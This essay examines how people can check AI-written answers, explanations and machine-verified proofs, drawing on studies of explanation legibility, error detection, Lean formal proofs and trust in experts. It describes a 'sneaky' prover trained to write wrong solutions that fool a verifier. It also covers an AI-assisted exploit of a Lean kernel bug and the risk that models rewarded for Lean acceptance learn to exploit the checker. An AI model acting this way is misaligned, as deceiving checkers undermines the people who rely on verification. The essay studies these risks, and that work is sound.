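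Measuring this takes far more judgements than 19 students can provide, so Zhu and colleagues used the three small models as readers, which had agreed moderately well with the students on the 40 competition problems. The models read seven AIs' answers to five sets of questions, and more accurate AIs tended to get lower scores for their explanations.

On grade-school word problems, DeepSeek-V3 answered 96% correctly, compared with 75% for OLMo2-7B, a small AI, but its explanations scored lower (0.57 versus 0.76). When DeepSeek-V3 was wrong and the readers would have rejected its answer unaided, they rejected it only 26% of the time after seeing its explanation, compared with 72% for OLMo2-7B.

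Reading a strong AI's explanations may therefore lead people to drop correct doubts. But the result could have other explanations, because DeepSeek-V3 got only about 4% of these problems wrong, so the figure is based on few mistakes, and the problems it failed were probably unusual. The pattern also has exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick on competition mathematics, which answered 90% of the problems correctly and still had the highest score of all seven AIs, 0.83.

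Comparing versions of one AI during its training removes some of these differences. One stage of training for Tulu 3.1, a small model, taught it which of two responses is preferable. Before that stage, the readers caught 72% of the wrong answers to word problems that they would otherwise have accepted. Afterward, they caught 60%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this kind of training makes all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so removes clues to the errors. The training also changes which problems the model gets wrong, so the drop may not be due to the explanations alone.

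They then tried rewriting the explanations. Breaking them into numbered steps lowered the scores on word problems for all three AIs they tested, and making the AI sound less certain hardly helped. Two methods that added information from outside the original explanation did better. For mathematics, a model compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the false ones, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09. With the second method, the reader still has to take something on trust, but from the checker rather than the original AI.

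### Training an AI to write solutions that people can check

OpenAI researchers had already found that better answers can come with worse explanations. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), they trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model solved more problems, but it began to solve each one in several ways, and its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those from before the training.

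Their remedy was a game between two models. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, then trained a much larger model in two roles. They rewarded the larger model in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. They then trained the verifier on the new solutions, including the incorrect ones it had scored highly, and repeated the process.

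After several rounds, the contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as solutions written before any training. The model solved more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the version rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers call this shortfall a legibility tax. A verifier with about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power worked well, but a much smaller one made the training unstable, and one of equal size didn't become harder to fool.

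The sneaky solutions also improved, as their flaws became more local and harder for the contractors to catch, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design problems. A hurried reader can therefore benefit from the training only if their AI has the helpful role. The reader can't tell this from the solution and has to rely on the developer.

### Where readers find a planted error

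Lay readers might be better at checking an AI's reasoning if the AI set it out in a more orderly way. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested this on 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 solved short problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning in six formats. The researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in every format, and planted a single error in some of the solutions. Participants had to say which step contained the error, if there was one. These are the results for four of the formats.

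| Format | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution | Liked this format best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Comparing plain reasoning with templates isn't fair, because the researchers planted errors in factual problems only for the template and smaller-question formats. But readers still found 90.5% of the errors in the smaller-question format, so the factual problems can't fully explain the templates' poor result. Comparing plain reasoning with the plan is fairer, since both had errors only in arithmetic and logic. People missed more than two fifths of the errors in the plan, which was the most popular format.

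Each person looked for errors in only one problem, in all six formats, so the numbers behind the table are small. The figures for plain reasoning and templates correspond to 21 readers out of 22 and 12 out of 23, which is a big difference even in a small sample. The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Lim and colleagues emphasize that readers of the smaller questions raised them 2.7 times as often as readers of plain reasoning, but the percentages amount to about five people against two. Participants also saw correct and flawed solutions to the same problem, so they could have found some errors just by comparing them.

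These readers could in principle check every step, since most of the problems needed only simple arithmetic or logic. That makes the result for the plan more worrying for someone like the knee patient. An orderly layout can apparently hide an error that the reader is able to recognise, and the knee argument, with its six numbered steps, has an orderly layout too.

### Missing steps and confident wording

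*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice several kinds of error in an AI's reasoning, including missing steps, which don't appear on the page as a planted arithmetic error does. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable. Some workers saw sound reasoning. For the others, the researchers had removed an important step or added a contradiction or an invented detail. The workers then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

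Readers reported an error in 69.0% of the contradictory versions and 66.3% of those with invented details, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound versions. They were therefore 2.7 times as likely to report no error when the reasoning was sound as when it contained a contradiction, but only 1.4 times as likely when it was sound as when it was missing a step. This makes the absence of a reported error much weaker evidence that no step is missing than that there is no contradiction.

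Some of these readers may not have made a mistake. People often leave out a premise because everybody knows it, and a reader who can supply it has no reason to object. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It is serious for moral questions, where readers have strong views of their own, and perhaps less serious for medical advice, where the patient doesn't know what the missing premise would be.

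Workers who noticed an error in flawed reasoning rated their trust in the AI at 1.99 out of 7. Those who missed the error trusted the AI about as much as readers of sound reasoning did (3.12 versus 3.23). The difference between those who noticed and those who didn't doesn't show that trusting people look less carefully, because everyone answered the question about errors before rating their trust, and reporting an error is likely to lower the rating that follows.

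Workers also reported errors more often when the reasoning contained tentative words such as "might" and "perhaps" (50.4% of cases) than when it contained confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious" (40.5%). Their trust ratings hardly changed. These percentages appear to include reasoning without errors, so confident wording may have reduced false reports of errors as well as correct ones.

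Six AI models that checked the same reasoning also found missing steps less often than contradictions or inventions. But their performance depended heavily on the instructions. When asked only whether there was an error, an AI checker found 31% of the missing steps and objected to 20% of the sound versions. When given a list of error types to look for, it found 79% and objected to sound reasoning no more often. When the instructions concentrated on missing steps, it found 90% but also objected to half of the sound versions. Discrimination, the first rate minus the second, was therefore 11, 59 and 40 points respectively.

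The knee patient could use this idea by asking a second AI what kinds of things might be missing from the argument, instead of whether the argument is right. No human reader in these experiments received such a list, so it is unclear how much it would help a person looking for gaps alone.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple theory of when explanations help a person who makes the final decision after an AI gives advice. Ideally, the two together do better than either would alone. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can bring this about only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice, and that it matters much less whether the explanation truthfully describes how the AI reached its advice.

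The usual example is a maze, another problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. An AI draws a route to show that there is a way through. If the route crosses a wall, the person has to search for themselves, because a bad route doesn't prove that there is no good one. Even a poor AI is useful when people can check its answers this way. Fok imagines an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose answers people can verify perfectly. With its help, someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82%, and someone who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%.

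In support, Fok lists 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments and classifies 24 of them as tasks where the explanation didn't allow verification. Most of these explanations showed which words or facts had influenced the AI most. In 21 of the 24, people with the AI's help did no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever did best. They did better in the other three, but it isn't clear that the explanations were the reason, since the AI's answer and stated confidence were enough. In all five tasks where the explanation did allow verification, people with the AI's help did better than either alone.

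This split is remarkably neat, which may be partly because Fok classified the explanations after the results were known. The line between the two kinds isn't always obvious. Two of the tasks were multiple-choice questions about long texts, with reasons given in ordinary language. Fok counts the reasons as verifiable in the experiment where people could question the AI, but not in the other. Being able to question the AI may have been the important difference, but anyone who knew the results would have been tempted to draw the line there.

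The theory also allows for degrees, so it is more relevant to a partially checkable argument. If the AI draws 90% of the route through the maze, Fok expects this to help, since the person can finish the rest. The knee argument has gaps too, but the patient can't fill them, so a better comparison would be a 90% route that the person can't finish.

In another of Fok's mazes, the person must find the nearest of three exits. The AI names an exit and draws a path to it. The person can confirm that the path works but not that the other two exits are farther away, so the explanation hardly helps. Drawing the shortest path to each exit, which Fok predicts would solve the problem, would solve only part of it. The person could see that each path is open and compare their lengths, but would still be taking the AI's word that no shorter path exists. Similarly, the patient would be taking the AI's word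 that no better trial reached the opposite conclusion.

Palod and colleagues' participants may have judged better with the reasoning, even though they supposedly couldn't verify any of it. This result is compatible with Fok's theory, because high-school graduates can check some of the algebra in a hard physics problem, and the theory predicts some benefit from that. A clearer test would compare explanations with and without something to verify. Palod and colleagues cite a study that comes close, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), on general-knowledge questions. In that study, explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources, which readers can open as the patient did with the Finnish paper, made people rely less on the AI's wrong answers.

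Fok also objects to judging people by whether they accepted the right answers. Someone who trusts an AI that is right 99.999% of the time has behaved sensibly even when it is wrong. Fok would rather judge people by whether they relied on whichever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI, which is close to Zagzebski's test for deferring to an authority.

The difference is large for an AI with a good record. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and a reader accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as the people who saw the full reasoning in Palod and colleagues' experiment. That reader judges only 72% of the answers correctly, while someone who accepts every answer is right 90% of the time. An answer that the reader rejects still has an 83% chance of being right.

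## AI-written proofs that a machine has checked and few people have read

In mathematics, someone who can't follow an AI's argument can sometimes get a computer to check every step. The most prominent example so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it doesn't always stay smooth. A fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

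According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to put it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The written version has 166 pages and the Lean version 616,000 lines. Soon afterwards, Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) noted that nobody had publicly said they had read all of the written version.

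People have since read parts of the paper. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quoted Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who uses AI in his research, as saying that the paper "is not written for humans". In late September, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) described the independent review as incomplete. The first two papers to study the construction had taken it as stated. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) closely compared some of the written estimates with the Lean version, but the comparison covers only a few of the 166 pages.

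Mathematicians believed the result before the proof had been read in full. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given them confidence in it, and three days after the announcement the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled".

### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A Lean proof starts with a statement of the theorem in that language. For example, the theorem that there is no largest prime takes one line to state, and the line means "for every number n, there is a prime p at least as large as n."

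Euclid's argument multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to n, adds one, and shows that the result has a prime factor larger than n. If n is 5, for example, the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. A formal version of this argument rarely spells out every inference. Instead, its author uses tactics, which are programs that search for the missing steps.

Finally, a small program called the kernel accepts the finished proof only if every inference follows the rules. The tactics don't have to be reliable, because the kernel checks what they produce. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, adds that users can export a proof and check it with a separate program.

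An author can still leave a gap, but must mark it with the word "sorry", and Lean reports it. An author can also add an axiom, a claim that Lean accepts without proof, and Lean lists that too. Mathematicians expect three standard axioms on the list. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

| Part of the result | Who can check it | What everyone else takes on trust |
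|---|---|---|
| The formal statement | A mathematician who reads Lean | It says what the announcement says |
| The definitions behind it | The same mathematician, though many people have already read those in Lean's shared library | Words such as "prime" and "smooth" have their usual meaning |
| The axioms and gaps | Anyone who can run Lean | Somebody has looked at the list |
| The inferences | The kernel | The kernel works correctly |
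| The kernel | Programmers, and people who run a separate checker | The remaining software and the computer |

The kernel checks every inference, so spot checks of them are unnecessary. It also largely removes the need to trust whoever wrote the proof, because its result would be the same if a known liar had sent the same 616,000 lines.

### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program, and in 2026 people found bugs in it. In its release notes of 22 July, Lean (2026) described one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of an OpenAI model. Six days later, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a more serious one, which could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had used AI to produce an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a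 famous claim about whole numbers, that exploited this bug. The developers released the fix within an hour of receiving a report.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) say in *The Industrialization of Noise* that independent checkers also missed the error because they shared the kernel's blind spots. But according to Lean's release notes, an outside checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, though it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Separate checkers therefore provide some independent evidence, but less when a proof's author is looking for bugs in all of them.

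An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger such a bug. AI-written proofs deserve more suspicion, because developers who reward a model whenever Lean accepts its proof could train it to exploit the kernel. The best protection is to check the proof again with a corrected version of Lean and with a separate checker. This matters for ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August as *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that the published files specified Lean 4.32.0, which predates both repairs. But the files also came with settings for an independent check, so nobody has to rely on OpenAI's own run.

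### Whether the formal statement means what people think

Acceptance by the kernel is very strong evidence that a proof establishes its formal statement, but almost no evidence that the statement matches what its author intended. A mistranslated theorem can pass as easily as a faithful one, so passing the check has a likelihood ratio of about one for whether the translation is faithful.

*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem, which says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The theorem assumes that the natural numbers start at 1. An AI that allowed zero could produce a formally valid proof that Fermat's theorem is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

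Something similar has happened in practice. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early attempt to formalize a theorem about primes in Isabelle, another proof assistant. The definition of "prime" was wrong, and no number satisfied it. Isabelle accepted the proof because any claim about all primes is true if there are none.

No formal check can rule out every mistake of this kind. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, explain why with an argument they trace to the philosopher James Fetzer. To compare a formal statement with the intended one, a program would need a formal version of the intended statement too. Somebody would then have to judge whether that version was faithful, which is the original problem again. People can still gather evidence by testing the definitions, for example by asking Lean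 to prove that 7 is prime and 8 is not. The same test would have exposed the mistake in Isabelle.

Suppose a mathematician thinks there is a 99.9% chance that a checked proof establishes its formal statement, and a 95% chance that the statement correctly expresses the intended theorem. The chance that the proof establishes the intended theorem is then about 95%. Running more checkers could raise this by at most a tenth of a percentage point, while reading the statement carefully could raise it by several points.

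Kallel and El Louadi found that the files stating the theorems in the *Ten Advances* make up only 0.26% of the Lean text, but introduce 218 definitions of their own, often where they could have used the shared library's. The files for a result about the closest vector problem, a hard problem about grids of points, even define their own model of a computer. An expert has to compare each definition with its usual meaning. OpenAI describes the material in its records as "agent-reviewed", which doesn't show that a human expert has made these comparisons.

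Kallel and El Louadi's main example of the danger is less convincing. A critic claimed that one of the ten results, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, used groups that lack a property the conjecture requires. The dispute was still unresolved four weeks later, which Kallel and El Louadi blame on the shortage of people qualified to settle it. But they also report that the formal statement includes this property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has checked that the groups have it, and the objection fails unless the kernel's check was wrong. A specialist could have answered the critic by reading the definition, without rechecking the group theory.

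Even a faithful statement may be narrower than a headline suggests. The Clay Institute's official Navier–Stokes problem has several versions, and OpenAI proved the ones in which an outside force pushes the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the versions without a force.

### A checked theorem with an unchecked paper

A formal proof can also differ from the written argument it is meant to translate. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted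 the translation could have concluded that the original argument was right.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes proof. One written lemma limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. For a pressure estimate, the Lean version has a different bound, proved by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean check doesn't show that the written estimates are right, though they don't say the estimates are wrong.

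An error in the paper therefore wouldn't necessarily refute the theorem, since the Lean proof may not use the faulty step. A mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's lemmas also can't assume that Lean has checked it. They have to find the Lean version and see whether the two statements match.

### What human reviewers checked

The Sienickis' audit looks at how much of the written proofs in the *Ten Advances* people had checked by late August. It draws on 18 assessments, at least one for each of the ten chapters. None reports a confirmed, unresolved serious error in a main result, but the assessments vary in depth.

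For the first chapter, on a bound used in sphere packing, one reviewer recalculated the central constant and got the same value, about 0.6044, but didn't rederive all of the estimates behind the result. The reviewers of the chapter on the closest vector problem reconstructed the argument and checked the exponents, although some calculations remained too abbreviated to follow easily. The third chapter relies on results from earlier papers, and a reviewer warned that the conventions in those papers have to match those in the new proof. Three chapters had only one assessment each.

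The largest remaining doubt concerns chapter eight, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture. One reviewer recommended minor revisions, and the other wanted major ones because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to verify. Neither found an error. Lean had checked a formal version of this theorem, so the compressed steps are mainly a problem for readers who want to follow the written proof.

The only apparent error was the reviewers' own. In chapter six, they initially objected to a formula about the probability of success. The typeset paper had a bar over one symbol, which made it the probability of failure, but the text-extraction software had dropped the bar. The objection was correct for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it once they saw the original.

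Later research further supports some of the results. Another researcher proved a stronger theorem about the closest vector problem, and it implies OpenAI's theorem if the two use the same definitions. Other mathematicians used the third chapter's method to construct new examples, which they could hardly have done without understanding it.

The audit is weaker evidence than its title suggests. The Sienickis organised the reviews, took part in them and used AI to help write the article. They also warn that 18 assessments shouldn't be taken to mean 18 independent reviewers.

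### Is a computer's check a reason or just testimony?

Philosophers have argued about computer proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a program that checked nearly 2,000 cases. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko questioned whether an argument that no mathematician had surveyed in full was a proof in the traditional sense. He argued that accepting it brought empirical evidence into mathematics, because the case for the theorem rested partly on the fact that a computer had produced a certain result. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admired a genius named Simon so much that they began to accept "Simon says" as a proof. He worried that mathematicians might be treating a computer in much the same way.

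Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey replied in 2024 that what matters is what the program does. They think Appel and Haken's program can give mathematicians knowledge that doesn't depend on observation, because it automates reasoning that people already use. They think a language model is too opaque for its output alone to provide such knowledge, but that mathematicians can gain it if a proof checker that automates human checking approves the model's proof, even if the proof is too long for anyone to survey.

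On this view, the Lean check makes the Navier–Stokes proof different in kind from the AI's bare word. DeDeo and Duede's later paper shows that people still need ordinary evidence to judge whether a formal statement is faithful. They can test its definitions, compare it with the original and see whether it helps them understand the mathematics, but these checks can only make them more confident, not deductively certain.

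Tymoczko was right that using a computer involves evidence about a physical process, but so does reading a proof, since a reader depends on eyesight and memory. His comparison with Simon is weaker, because the Martians have to take Simon's word for what he did, while anyone can run the Lean proof on their own computer and try another checker. Someone who hasn't done this still relies on testimony, but only for a report that others can easily test. According to Klowden and Tao, mathematicians came to accept computer proofs by asking for code others could rerun and separate tests of the results, much as natural scientists do.

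DeMillo and Lipton, who argued similarly against computer verification in 1979, still reject machine-checked proofs that nobody can read. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using its proof, and that a machine's approval gives only one bit of information. Reading a proof gives much more, but one reliable bit is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Their objection is stronger against OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026, because Lean had checked only 162 of them. For the other 560, a reader has to study the argument, find someone who has, or trust the AI.

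### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

Klowden and Tao say that experienced mathematicians often judge a proof by its "smell" before checking the details. A good proof shows where the difficulty lies and how the argument overcomes it. They warn that AI could produce "odorless" proofs, which are correct but give readers much less insight than they expect.

The Navier–Stokes paper seems to be like this so far. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it. By contrast, Gamburd reports that Tristan Buckmaster explained the main ideas of another AI-assisted proof about fluids to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

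Some of the difficulty of reading AI-written formal proofs is measurable. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares 96 projects from OpenAI's library with Lean's shared library, which people have built up over years. An author can often shorten a proof by proving a repeated piece once and reusing it. The OpenAI proofs achieved 31% of the shortening available from such reuse, compared with 73% for the shared library. Intermediate claims made 40% of the OpenAI proofs longer, compared with 13% of the shared library's. Readers normally expect these claims to show how an argument works, but many of those in the OpenAI proofs contributed nothing to the argument.

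Kallel and El Louadi point out that people who read a proof line by line used to check, in passing, whether the theorem made sense, because they had to understand what it was about. The kernel can't do this, so when a machine checks the proof, someone has to examine the statement separately, and that step is easy to skip.

Their example of people doing both comes from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the day of the announcement, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof, which they had checked themselves, and traced its main ideas to earlier work. In late September, researchers were only beginning to study the Navier–Stokes construction this way.

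## Subjects in which a layperson can check none of the steps that matter

Hardly anyone can follow the Navier–Stokes proof, but a computer can check it, and an outsider can find out that this has been done. Many subjects have no such procedure. Someone might ask an AI whether a moral theory is right, or what research would make future AI systems safer, and get an argument in which a layperson can't check any of the steps that could easily be wrong. They can still check the quotations and the sums, but in the knee model three easy checks like that added only two percentage points.

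It also matters whether laypeople can eventually observe the result. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. A total solar eclipse is visible from a given place only about once every 375 years, so a date picked at random has less than a one in 100,000 chance of being right. One correct prediction is therefore excellent evidence of expertise, even to people who know no astronomy.

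The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a subject a cognitive island if only experts can recognise the experts in it. That happens when outsiders have no test of expertise and can't use one from a related subject. Ethics and art criticism may be islands. Theoretical physics isn't one, because engineers use it to build machines that either work or don't. Knee surgery isn't one either, because hospitals can count how many patients later need a new knee.

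Nguyen doesn't think novices on an island are helpless, but he describes how someone with slightly poor judgement can choose a poor adviser, whose advice makes their judgement worse, so they choose an even worse adviser next time. He calls this a "runaway echo chamber", and it may feel like steady progress to the person in it.

### When being convinced is no evidence

Scott Alexander describes a milder version of the problem in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously correct too, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He escaped by reading other crackpots, who were about as convincing but contradicted one another. Noah's Flood can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's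 orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what the professors believe. His argument has three premises:

- A1: In this field, false arguments convince me as often as true ones.
- A2: If so, finding an argument convincing is no evidence that its conclusion is true.
- A3: Without new evidence, I should keep the opinion I started with.

A2 follows from Bayes' rule, because the likelihood ratio is one. The reader also can't dismiss a theory because the case for it sounds weak, since if true and false arguments convince equally often, they also fail to convince equally often. A3 is hard to dispute, but Alexander goes beyond it when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that an unorthodox historian was right. If he gave the theory a one in a thousand chance before hearing the argument, he should still give it that chance afterward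 instead of dropping to zero.

A1 is the doubtful premise. If five incompatible theories convince a reader, at least four false arguments have succeeded, so the reader is easy to fool. But A1 compares how often true and false arguments convince a reader, and Alexander has no figure for how often true ones convince him. His conclusion may still hold if the two rates are not exactly equal. Suppose a reader gives a theory a one in a thousand chance, and true arguments convince them 1.19 times as often as false ones, as with the earlier reader who judged by plausibility. Being convinced raises the chance only to about one in 840. Such weak evidence would matter more to a reader who started undecided.

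A1 doesn't hold in every field. The high-school graduates who read an AI's full reasoning on hard exam problems accepted more of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Alexander usually trusts his own reason, except on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

In some fields A1 may even be too optimistic. The false theories that reach laypeople are mostly ones that sound good to laypeople, whereas a true theory can survive by convincing specialists. If a reader finds 80% of the false arguments they meet convincing but only 60% of the true ones, then finding an argument convincing should lower their estimate of the chance that it is true from 50% to 43%.

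### Whether the argument also undermines trust in experts

A1 to A3 imply that Alexander should keep his earlier opinion, not that he should believe the professors. By the same reasoning, someone brought up on Velikovsky would keep believing Velikovsky. Alexander notices this problem, and remarks that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird. The contradictions between crackpots don't show that the professors are right either. If ten incompatible theories, including the professors', are equally convincing, at least nine are wrong, but the reader can't tell from this which ones.

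He needs another argument for preferring the professors, perhaps that they have studied the evidence for decades and catch one another's mistakes. He also has to be able to tell whether that argument is good. A1 is about one field at a time, so this isn't circular. A person can be hopeless at judging claims about the Bronze Age and fairly good at judging which institutions tend to get things right.

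They can also be wrong about institutions. A law student who commented on the essay had been researching compulsory sterilisation in the United States and found that nearly everyone involved, from the Supreme Court down, had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. Only one justice dissented when the Court upheld the practice in *Buck v. Bell*. Alexander accepts that his policy has a drawback. He thinks people who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

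### Who is still listening at the last stage

A layperson who gives up on the arguments can ask what people who have studied them think. The economist Philip Trammell points out a problem with this when an argument has several stages. Usually, only people who accept the first stage go on to hear the second. One of his examples is the claim that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and talent.

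Suppose an argument has five stages, and 1,000 people hear the first. Each stage convinces 80% of those who hear it, and the rest stop listening. Only 410 people reach the last stage, and 328 of them accept it, so 80% of the people who have heard the whole argument believe its conclusion. But if all 1,000 had heard every stage and needed to accept all five, only about a third would have believed it. The believers can also tell any sceptic that 80% of the people who heard the stage the sceptic rejected found it convincing.

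This can happen whether the claim is true or false. Suppose each of five stages convinces 80% of its listeners if the claim is true and 75% if it is false, and only those who are convinced go on to the next stage. A person who has reached the last stage is then only 1.07 times as likely to end up believing the claim if it is true as if it is false. For a person chosen from everyone who heard the first stage, the ratio is 1.38. An outsider would therefore learn more from everyone who started than from those who reached the last stage, but hardly anyone keeps track of the people who left.

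The filter doesn't always mislead. If most people who drop out of a mathematics course do so because they can't follow it, the remaining students' agreement is better evidence than the dropouts' doubts. Trammell assumes instead that people leave because of random errors in how strong an argument seems to them. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a field has lost its critics or just its weaker students.

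### Judging the expert instead of the argument

Goldman's answer for the novice is to judge the experts themselves, using his five kinds of evidence, from skill in argument to track records.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are good signs of reliability and that people use them. But he argues that using them well enough to settle a dispute between experts takes expertise. Skilful debate is the easiest sign to fake. He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

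Agreement among experts is better evidence, and easier to find out about. Goldman says it adds weight only if the experts don't simply repeat one another. Critics of climate science use this point when they say the consensus is groupthink. To answer them, a novice has to know how much climate scientists *should* rely on one another. Some reliance is normal, since co-authors often can't repeat each other's work, and biologists accept evolutionary theory partly on trust. Levy argues that the right amount differs from one field to the next, and that only people in the field can judge it. Citation counts have the same weakness, because scientists tend to ignore people their community regards as cranks, whether or not the community is right.

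Credentials are a particular problem in subjects where a layperson can check none of the steps that matter, because the people who award them belong to the profession itself. An association of astrologers, for example, can certify astrologers. A track record would help most, but in these subjects a layperson can't tell which of an expert's past claims were right.

Levy concludes that the tests only extend trust a person already has. Someone who trusts good sources will use them to find more good sources, while someone who trusts a crank will find more cranks. His argument is persuasive for long-running public disputes, where each side has its own professors and its own account of the other side's motives. It weakens the case for the tests less when the experts mostly agree and the novice has no reason to suspect them, as is usual when someone asks about a common illness. Levy counts a near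 consensus as a strong reason to believe, other things being equal.

### Which tests still work on an AI

| Evidence about the speaker | When the speaker is an AI | On a cognitive island |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in argument | Nearly worthless, since AIs argue fluently for right and wrong answers | Nearly worthless |
| Agreement | Other AIs may share its training data; human experts who have checked the argument count for more | Counts only if the experts are reliable and the novice can find them |
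| Credentials | Scores on tests set by experts | Shows agreement with the examiners |
| Interests | Those of the developer, and any bias towards pleasing the user | Still relevant, but shows only a reason for suspicion |
| Track record | Researchers can measure it on thousands of questions | Missing, because nobody outside the field can mark the answers |

In an ordinary subject, an AI has an advantage over a human expert in its track record, but that advantage disappears in a subject where a layperson can check none of the steps that matter. A novice might fall back on the AI's record in a related subject that has known answers. But results from the small models trained on mathematics show that two systems can score almost the same on verifiable questions and very differently on open-ended ones.

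A layperson can test an AI by asking it the same question in two separate conversations and changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. This works better on an AI than on a human expert, who would remember the first answer. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and the layperson needs no expertise to see that. Alexander used the same kind of evidence when he noticed that his crackpots contradicted one another. But an AI may be consistently wrong, so this test is much better at exposing a bad adviser than at finding a good one.

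### Safety research, where the experts disagree

Much of AI safety research is conceptual. Researchers argue about how systems more capable than today's would behave, and often no experiment can yet show who is right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) looked at a somewhat easier subject, proposals for empirical safety research. An AI, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

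Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, all the researchers are equally good at spotting it, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers who are each right with probability p will then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 53% when p is about 62%. Asking one of them would therefore raise a layperson's chance of picking the better proposal from 50% to 62%. Even 62% may be too high, because with 370 comparisons the true rate of agreement could easily be 50%, the same as for guessing.

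Discussion helped only in some cases. When a researcher was strongly confident afterwards, researchers from the other pair agreed 68% of the time. Across all confidence levels, they agreed 49% of the time, no better than before the discussion.

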